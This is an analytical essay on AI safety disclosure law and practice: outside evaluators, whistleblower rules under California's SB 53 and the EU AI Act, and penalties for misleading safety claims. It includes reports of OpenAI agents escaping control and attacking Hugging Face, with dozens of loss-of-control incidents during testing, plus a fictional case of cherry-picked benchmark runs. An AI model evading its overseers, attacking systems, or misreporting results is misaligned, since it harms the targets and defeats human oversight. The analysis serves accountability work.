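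Cost seems less of a problem for companies this large. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit thorough enough to examine internal records might cost $1 million. That is at most 1 percent of the research budget of any developer that counts as large under the ASSURE Act. Evaluators who stay all year would cost more. Honest work may also cost more than usual, as in Gujarat, where the new fee was nearly double the old average.

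Embedded evaluators may come to share the developer's views, since they would eat lunch with its staff and might hope to work there someday. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Better incentives still improved auditors' reporting in Gujarat, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

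The field is also small, so people move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves aren't evidence of bias, and a state that banned them might struggle to find any qualified reviewers. Rotating evaluators between developers and requiring a waiting period before they join one would reduce the risk of bias, but would also sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes embedding evaluators useful.

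State officials could pressure evaluators too. A governor might want a soft report on a major local employer or a harsh one on a political opponent. Encode AI, an advocacy group, raised a similar concern about SB 813's proposed commission and asked for the Legislature to share in the appointments. Encode now co-sponsors the ASSURE Act, where the same question will come up.

The industry's main argument against California's laws is that they fragment regulation. BSA called a state framework for verifiers "premature" and warned that separate California rules could conflict with national and international standards still in development. This is a weak objection to SB 813, because companies can ignore a voluntary framework. It would be stronger if several states each sent their own evaluators into the same company, because those teams would ask for much of the same evidence and the developer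 would have to protect its secrets from all of them. States could avoid most of the duplication by accepting one another's reviews.

### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

A state could borrow the main parts of the Gujarat system without stationing anyone permanently at a developer. Large developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their research spending. A public body would draw a reviewer at random from those with the right expertise and no conflicts of interest. The developer could object to a reviewer on security grounds. The public body would rule on each objection and publish how many each developer had made.

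A second team would then recheck part of the work. For the cyber benchmark, it could regrade a random 30 of the 150 transcripts, the same 20 percent share as in Gujarat. If the first reviewer had approved ten wrong grades, the second team would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The fund could pay a bonus for accuracy on checks like this, which have a correct answer.

The public body shouldn't pay reviewers a bonus for judging that a risk is low or high, because nobody can recheck that judgment in the same way, and reviewers might just say what they expect the second team to say. For the broadest claims, the public body could assign two reviewers who work separately and publish both conclusions. Readers would then see any disagreement, whereas under today's arrangements the developer might have hired only the more favorable reviewer.

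## Can whistleblower channels correct a misleading document?

They can, but usually only indirectly. A whistleblower can report an omitted fact to a manager, director or public official who has the power to get the document corrected. Neither California's whistleblower rules nor the EU's require those people to tell the document's readers about the omission.

Whistleblowers are useful because templates and outside reviews depend on what a developer writes down or shares. An employee may remember a failed test that nobody recorded, or notice that a published table is missing a row. In Anthropic's staff survey, the one employee who never directly answered the follow-up question could have corrected the company's claim before METR repeated it.

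Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders are an important source of exposure, but far from the only one. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators about 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

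Among employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed as a result. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. However, health care differs from those industries in other ways, and the study could include only frauds that were eventually exposed. Still, correcting AI risk documents may depend on insiders even more than correcting company accounts does, because few outsiders can examine an unreleased model.

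### What SB 53 protects

The strongest protections in SB 53 are for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on AGORA, a frontier developer may not retaliate against covered employees for certain disclosures, or use a contract or policy to prevent them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

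- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Developers must inform covered employees of these rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them every year.

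Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send that person monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

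An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

Lawsuits are slow, so the employee can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules, and must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the developer can still discipline the employee for something unrelated. An employee who wins may also recover attorney's fees.

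### The lowest of eight runs

Suppose the fictional developer never registered a plan for its cyber benchmark. A staff evaluator ran the test eight times, with 150 fresh tasks each time. The scores were 54, 58, 60, 60, 60, 62, 62 and 64 percent, which average 60. The system card reports only the 54 percent score and correctly states that it is below the 55 percent alarm level.

The evaluator is very probably a covered employee, because their job is to assess cyber risk. But a claim of catastrophic danger would be weak. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while this benchmark measures how much the model helps an untrained human attacker. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. The evaluator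 would also struggle to show that a score of 60 percent means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A claim that the developer violated SB 53 looks more promising. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. "No serious cyber risk" might fall outside the first ban, for the same reason that the danger claim is weak. But if the framework promises to average repeated runs, and the system card claims that the company followed it, the evaluator has a good case.

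If the framework doesn't mention repeated runs, the company could argue that it broke no rule. The evaluator could lose that argument and still be protected by the law, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Seven hidden scores, all above the alarm level, seem like a decent basis for that belief. Pre-registration would also help. If the framework required the company to follow a registered plan, the evaluator could compare the system card with the plan.

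The protection also depends on whom the evaluator tells. The table combines SB 53 with California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or to certain people inside the company.

| Whom the evaluator tells | Does the law protect the evaluator? |
|---|---|
| The head of evaluations | Yes, as a person with authority over the evaluator |
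| The anonymous internal channel | Yes, with reasonable cause; good faith alone may not be enough if the company finds out who wrote the report |
| The Attorney General | Yes |
| The Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Yes, for a suspected violation of law; apparently not for a danger that breaks no law |
| A member of Congress | Unclear, because a member may not count as a "federal authority" |
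| An outside reviewer, such as METR | SB 53 doesn't list outside reviewers |
| A journalist, or the public | No explicit protection |

The omission of outside reviewers matters because reviewers such as METR use staff interviews to check a company's claims. An evaluator who told an interviewer about the other seven runs might have less protection than one who told the Attorney General.

Anonymity may not help much either. If only four people saw all eight scores, the company has only four people to suspect when someone reports the scores anonymously. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify the source, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to.

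Even if the developer behaves perfectly toward the evaluator, the system card may stay wrong for months. If the model comes out on March 4 and the evaluator uses the internal channel on March 10, the first update is due around April 10, and the directors might not see the report until June. The internal process requires the company to say what it has done, but doesn't require it to correct the system card.

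The Attorney General can sue over a violation, which would make the problem public. Otherwise, readers may never hear about it. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the Attorney General or OES may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly summary of employees' reports, but it can include only anonymized, aggregated information, so customers can't use it to tell which system card to distrust.

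The evaluator could also be mistaken. Perhaps a bug had exposed the answers in seven of the runs, and the team was right to discard them. Someone who knows how these tests work could probably find out from the logs in an afternoon. LawAI urges the Attorney General's office and OES to get access to this kind of expertise. Without it, officials might dismiss a serious report or pursue an unfounded one.

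### Critics of the California rules

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening the safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that one of those amendments removed contractors.

That removal is probably the most damaging gap. Developers often hire contractors for safety work, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). A contractor who noticed in early 2026 that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, and reported it, would have had no protection under SB 53. LawAI suggests that some contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees, but few people would risk their income on that argument. SB 53 doesn't protect staff at outside evaluation firms either.

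Critics also object to the class of covered employees. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls it "quite narrow" and expects companies to exploit its qualifications in court. LawAI finds it ambiguous rather than clearly narrow. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more widely than the reporting rules do, because the theft of model weights counts even if it causes only a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security could therefore be covered, but a narrower reading might limit the class to the team that handles catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

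Luskin also objects that harm shouldn't have to reach such a dramatic level before an employee can blow the whistle. That is a fair criticism of how much danger an employee must show, but employees don't have to wait for a disaster. The law covers employees whose jobs concern the risk of critical safety incidents, whether or not one has occurred.

However, the danger must be very large. A risk to 49 people doesn't qualify, and the harm must come from a single incident. If a model seemed likely to contribute to twenty separate attacks that each killed ten people, the 200 deaths might not count. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. Nobody can reliably calculate such numbers for a new technology, so a cautious employee may keep quiet.

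The penalties for retaliation are also small. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could be a better deterrent, since it could bring damages as well as a court order. Luskin is less confident, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory damages. LawAI's reading seems more likely, since SB 53 also lets employees use remedies from other state laws, but the first employee to sue may have to pay to litigate the question.

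SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and the health care figures suggest that a reward might matter. But a share of the penalty wouldn't change much, because even 30 percent of the law's $1 million maximum would be only $300,000, possibly less than the value of the employee's stock in the company.

### The reply: any employee can report a violation

The criticisms are strongest when an employee wants to report a danger that breaks no law. For misleading documents, the more important rule is that every employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53. The act explicitly preserves California's general whistleblower law for people who aren't covered employees. LawAI says they could report a misleading statement, a missing transparency report, an incident the company should have reported but didn't, or a failure to follow the framework. It believes this is the first time employees have had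 legal protection for correcting what their companies say about frontier safety.

An engineer in the sales department who saw all eight scores on a shared screen could also report them to the Attorney General, so "illusion" seems too strong a word for the protections as a whole. But neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors.

The larger problem is that a document can mislead without clearly violating any rule. If the system card doesn't mention that the two testers asked for another month of work on the cyber benchmark, the testers may have no violation to report, and they could hardly show a danger to more than 50 people. They would be taking a risk if they told anyone outside the company. A required field for disagreements would help them, because an empty or false answer would be something specific to report.

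### Are internal reports a bad sign?

Research on ordinary businesses suggests that frequent internal reporting is a good sign, though a company might want few reports because a long list of complaints looks bad. In *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2018), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports at US public companies. When use of a company's reporting system was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over the following three years.

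This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because companies where people feel free to complain may be better run in general. Most workplace complaints also have little in common with a dispute over a benchmark score. But the result is a good reason not to treat silence as evidence of safety. If the Attorney General's first yearly report shows no reports from covered employees, developers may have had nothing to hide, or their staff may have been afraid to report, so publishing the number alone could create some misleading reassurance.

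### The EU's rules and reporting tool

The EU Code of Practice treats whistleblowing as part of a company's culture. Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what that looks like. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, they include:

- anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns
- internal channels that people actually use, with appropriate action on the reports
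- a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy
- no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe

The example about retaliation is broader than SB 53. It applies to anyone who learned the information through work for the company, which would include contractors, and it doesn't require a violation of law or a minimum number of deaths. But these are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could presumably adopt some and leave out others.

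The binding protection comes from Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. All member states have had to write the Directive into national law. It covers contractors, shareholders and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

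Legal protection for whistleblowers began to apply automatically to reports about the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that before then, other EU laws covered only some cases, such as those involving product safety or privacy. In a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission had warned potential whistleblowers that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaching a non-disclosure agreement.

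The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended one that July because they thought existing protections were too limited. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's developer can anonymously submit reports and documents in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

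The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is slow, but the deadline applies to a regulator rather than the company under suspicion, which is an advantage.

CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate channel for companies that build a developer's model into their own products. These companies can complain to the AI Office if they think the developer has failed to meet duties such as technical documentation, incident reporting or, for the most advanced models, risk assessment.

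The evaluator with the eight scores would have a clearer case under the Code than under SB 53. A Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding a risk, so leaving out seven runs is a failure whatever the company's framework says about averages. The AI Office could compare the evaluator's documents with the report it already holds and ask the developer for more transcripts. However, the Directive may not protect the evaluator, because it covers reports of violations of the AI Act, and the Code is only a voluntary way to show compliance.

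Geography may matter more, because the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably do little for an evaluator fired by a San Francisco office. SB 53 also doesn't list the AI Office among those a covered employee may tell. An American evaluator who used the EU tool would therefore depend mainly on anonymity for protection.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth far more than their salary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been there. The company then released most former employees from the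 promise not to criticize it.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce bans on criticizing them over risk-related concerns, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

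Lawfare connects SB 53's whistleblower provisions to this dispute, and the law addresses part of the letter. Large developers must now have a process for anonymous reports that reach their directors, and frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from going to the Attorney General. But SB 53 doesn't itself ban exit agreements that forbid public criticism, as long as the protected channels stay open. It also doesn't mention former employees, although those who have just left may be the most willing to talk.

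Some companies' own policies go further on this point. In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its frontier AI framework that it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised that no such clause would prevent people from disclosing that it existed. The same month, OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognizes their right to report to government agencies.

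Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check it against the company's contracts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press revealed its restrictive agreements. SB 53 requires companies to inform covered employees of their rights, but not to publish internal reporting policies.

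### The federal bill and California's AB 1

In May 2025, Republican Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill several of SB 53's gaps. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, without requiring them to prove that anyone broke the law or that a minimum number of people might die. SB 53 allows agreements that force employees into private arbitration, and the bill would void them.

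Congress hasn't passed the bill, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The bill covers security vulnerabilities and violations involving AI, but federal law has no specific equivalent of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it might help an employee with evidence of poorly protected model weights more than the evaluator with seven missing scores.

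In California, AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't include details. The bill could also help employees by requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, normally within 24 hours. According to the summary, it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, were serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. If AB 1 passes, a company that did not report such an incident would violate the law, and any employee who knew about it could report the violation.

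The bill's embedded evaluators could also make reporting easier, because staff would have an outsider on site who understands the tests. For that to work, the law would need to name those evaluators as people to whom employees and contractors can safely report.

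## What penalties follow a false or misleading safety statement?

In California, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have paid either penalty. When California sued OpenAI in November over its safety assurances, it relied on much older laws.

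### California's rule, element by element

SB 53 bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statements, as set out in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). No frontier developer of any size may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its own framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

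SB 53 bans false or misleading safety statements wherever they are made, so a chief executive could violate it in an interview or in a system card. But only large developers can be fined, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller developer that misled the public about bioweapons would violate SB 53 without risking a fine under it.

Both numbers are correct in the earlier fictional sentence, "The model scored 54 percent on our cyber benchmark, below our 55 percent alarm level, so it poses no serious cyber risk." The Attorney General would therefore probably have to argue that the sentence is misleading. That would be easy if the developer had run the test eight times, averaged 60 percent and reported only the lowest score.

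The statement must also be *materially* misleading, but SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a California court might apply a similar test. Rounding 54.4 down to 54 wouldn't matter, but a misstatement that put a dangerous model on the safe side of the alarm level would.

The hardest element to prove is that the statement is about a subject the ban covers. The ban may not cover the claim "no serious cyber risk", because the benchmark measures help for human attackers. The Attorney General could have a better case against the claim "below our 55 percent alarm level" if the framework promises to average repeated runs.

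Then comes the exemption, which depends on what happened inside the company:

| What happened | Good faith? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden bug in the grading program lowered the score, despite normal checks | Yes | Yes |
| The team ran the test once and ignored the margin of error | Yes | Doubtful, because specialists should know that one run on 150 tasks can't separate 54 from 55 percent |
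| A manager raised the alarm level from 50 to 55 percent after seeing the score | Depends on the manager's motive | Depends on whether the old level was really a mistake |
| The team ran the test eight times and reported the lowest score | No | No |

SB 53 exempts a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement isn't exempt. The law doesn't specify who has to prove this, though California courts usually put the burden on whoever claims an exemption. Whoever has the burden, the evidence would be in the company's emails and test logs.

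SB 53 also doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that turns out to be wrong. If the team found the grading bug in May, it could arguably leave the March system card unchanged. Repeating the score in June would be riskier, because the developer would be making a new statement that it no longer believed.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The closest thing to a real test of these rules began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI treated a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

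The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating also required special safeguards under OpenAI's framework, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but it had tried to clarify the point in the system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy.

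OpenAI's good faith would help it against a charge of making a misleading statement, but not necessarily against a charge of breaking the framework, because SB 53 penalizes that separately and the good-faith exemption covers only statements. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts must construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might favor the stricter reading, but the Attorney General hasn't publicly brought such a case.

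The dispute also shows that vague drafting can benefit developers. A developer whose framework requires "appropriate safeguards" can more easily argue that it complied than one whose framework lists specific safeguards. And a developer that uses the system card to resolve an ambiguity in its framework already knows which interpretation the new model would satisfy.

In July, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to have specified safeguards before it continues development. In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may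 have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The September allegation should be the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a promised document is on the website. The other two depend on what OpenAI's own terms mean and on facts about models that outsiders can't examine.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in $1 million every

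132,480 / 17,000 ≈ 7.8 minutes.

The $10 million maximum penalty in an earlier version of SB 53 would have equaled about 78 minutes of revenue. New York's RAISE Act sets penalties on a similar scale, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These sums are also small compared with the possible gain from misleading people. Anthropic's revenue runs at about $185 million a day. Suppose a company of that size can release a model one day earlier by writing "below our alarm level", and that the model brings in a tenth of its revenue. The extra day would bring in more than $18 million in sales, 18 times the maximum penalty for the statement.

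SB 53 sets the maximum penalty "per violation" without explaining how to count violations, so the Attorney General could try to count the same misleading claim in a system card, a blog post and a sales presentation as three. But SB 53 also requires the amount to depend on severity, and a judge might not think that one claim deserves the maximum three times.

Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit could let the state obtain internal test records and question staff under oath. A hospital or bank might also hesitate to buy from a developer that a court had found to be misleading people about safety. For the largest companies, these consequences are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

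### Fines under the AI Act

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties under the Act. The maximum fine is the same if the developer ignores a formal request for information or answers one with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or about $2 billion. This is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. However, the maximum is based on revenue from the previous financial year, so it lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate, and 3 percent of that is $168 million.

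The EU rule is better suited than California's to selective reporting because it covers "incomplete" information. If the AI Office formally requested every score on the cyber benchmark and the developer sent only the 54 percent score, the Commission wouldn't need to show that the score had misled anyone.

This part of the rule is weak because it protects the regulator from being misled, and a developer addresses its public system card to customers. A misleading sentence in the card might therefore not count as information supplied to the Commission. The AI Office could still ask the developer to substantiate the sentence, and a misleading answer would then be punishable.

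The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. It has made formal requests for information but doesn't appear to have fined anyone. A fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

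### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law as legal grounds, but not SB 53. Bonta requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

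A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim by the state under the Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and courts let the state use a breach of almost any other law as the unlawful practice. SB 53 doesn't rule out such a claim, because its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies.

The suit relies on OpenAI's public safety assurances. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments, and that "these statements were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The complaint's introduction describes these assurances in general terms and doesn't single out a system card. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. This resembles a charge under SB 53, but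 an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a published framework.

A correct number can mislead if readers take it to be complete. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have described all 27 accurately. Whether the public figure was misleading depends on whether OpenAI presented it as complete and whether both counts used the same definition of an incident.

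No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

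Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. The state had concluded that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Politico reported that the attack also fell outside the law's enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't depend on an incident, so Bonta might have argued that OpenAI's claims about isolated testing concerned its management of catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could have answered that nobody foresaw 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

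Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the law has no exemption for good faith. A judge can also order a company to change its practices and return money, whereas SB 53 provides only a penalty.

At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million, and courts have counted very large numbers of violations. California accused Johnson & Johnson of hiding serious risks of its pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. The courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. If a court treated each of 10,000 customers who received the fictional system card as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

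Other states have similar laws. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT, though the suit focuses on harms such as suicides and addiction among minors.

### Investors can sue too

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its safety statements now also have to satisfy securities law. Two federal rules matter most:

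- Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
- Rule 10b-5 covers statements made elsewhere, potentially including a system card that investors read. It prohibits false statements and half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because they omit an important fact. Investors have to show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the statement caused their losses.

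The potential sums are much larger than the penalties under SB 53. A 1 percent fall in the share price of a $1 trillion company reduces its market value by $10 billion, although only some shareholders could recover their losses. Investors couldn't recover these losses under SB 53, because it excludes any loss in the value of shares from its definition of property damage.

The law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but that wouldn't help much with the 54 percent sentence, because a test score is a fact about the past. The protection also doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. Calling "no serious cyber risk" an opinion might not protect the company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with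 what a reasonable investor would assume. The seven unreported scores above the alarm level would seem to be such facts.

A listed developer therefore has a reason to describe its risks frankly to investors while its system cards reassure customers. Anthropic's amended registration statement warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Readers and lawyers can now compare the two kinds of document.

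### Does liability reward silence?

If a developer can be penalized only for what it writes, its lawyers will tell it to write less. They might replace the fictional sentence with "We assessed cyber risk under our framework and concluded that release was appropriate." A court could hardly call that false, but without the score and the alarm level, readers couldn't spot the problem.

Some evidence from finance supports this worry. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied companies involved in 827 lawsuits over their disclosures. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information, and the study found no sign that its quality had improved. However, *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Field, Lowry and Shu, 2005) found no evidence that warning investors early about bad earnings provoked lawsuits, and some evidence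 that it prevented them. Both studies are about ordinary financial news, which investors can eventually check against a company's results, whereas an AI developer's vague safety claim may never be tested in this way.

Plaintiffs can also use a company's frank warnings against it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies for an injunction, and they quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence. They write that "Defendants are not wrong" about the dangers and must therefore be stopped. A cautious lawyer could respond to such a suit by advising companies to shorten their warnings.

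SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and a summary of each risk assessment and its results. A large developer that fails to do so faces the same $1 million maximum penalty as one that misleads. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, not a failure to publish, so on required subjects the law is stricter about silence than about an honest mistake.

But this reply applies only to the contents the law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require the number of refused tasks, the margin of error or the other seven scores. Securities law has the same gap. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. A developer that publishes 54 percent and hides the other runs has told a half-truth, while one that publishes no scores may avoid liability.

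There is a good argument for keeping the good-faith exemption, even though it weakens the ban. A developer that publishes 200 pages of detailed analysis will make more mistakes than one that publishes two, and without the exemption it would face more legal risk for being more open. The $1 million maximum penalty is harder to defend. Raising it alone would encourage vague wording, so lawmakers should pair a higher maximum with a list of required facts and penalties for blank or false entries.

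## Have disclosure rules changed safety practice or only paperwork?

Disclosure rules have changed the paperwork, but nobody has yet shown that they changed how developers test, protect or release their models. The rules are also new. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the AI Office gained its power to fine developers that August.

Researchers have mostly studied the documents, because outsiders can download them. Evidence about what happens inside the companies tends to come out when something goes wrong, as it did in July 2026.

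### Three scores for the same companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

The team also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores are not due only to unachievable criteria. Some gaps look easy to close. The median company got zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 got zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without any way to measure them.

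The marks are harsh partly because of the standard the researchers used. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and graded the companies against a model of good risk management that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. But they published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any score. They graded only whether commitments appeared in writing, and they warn that companies may not keep them.

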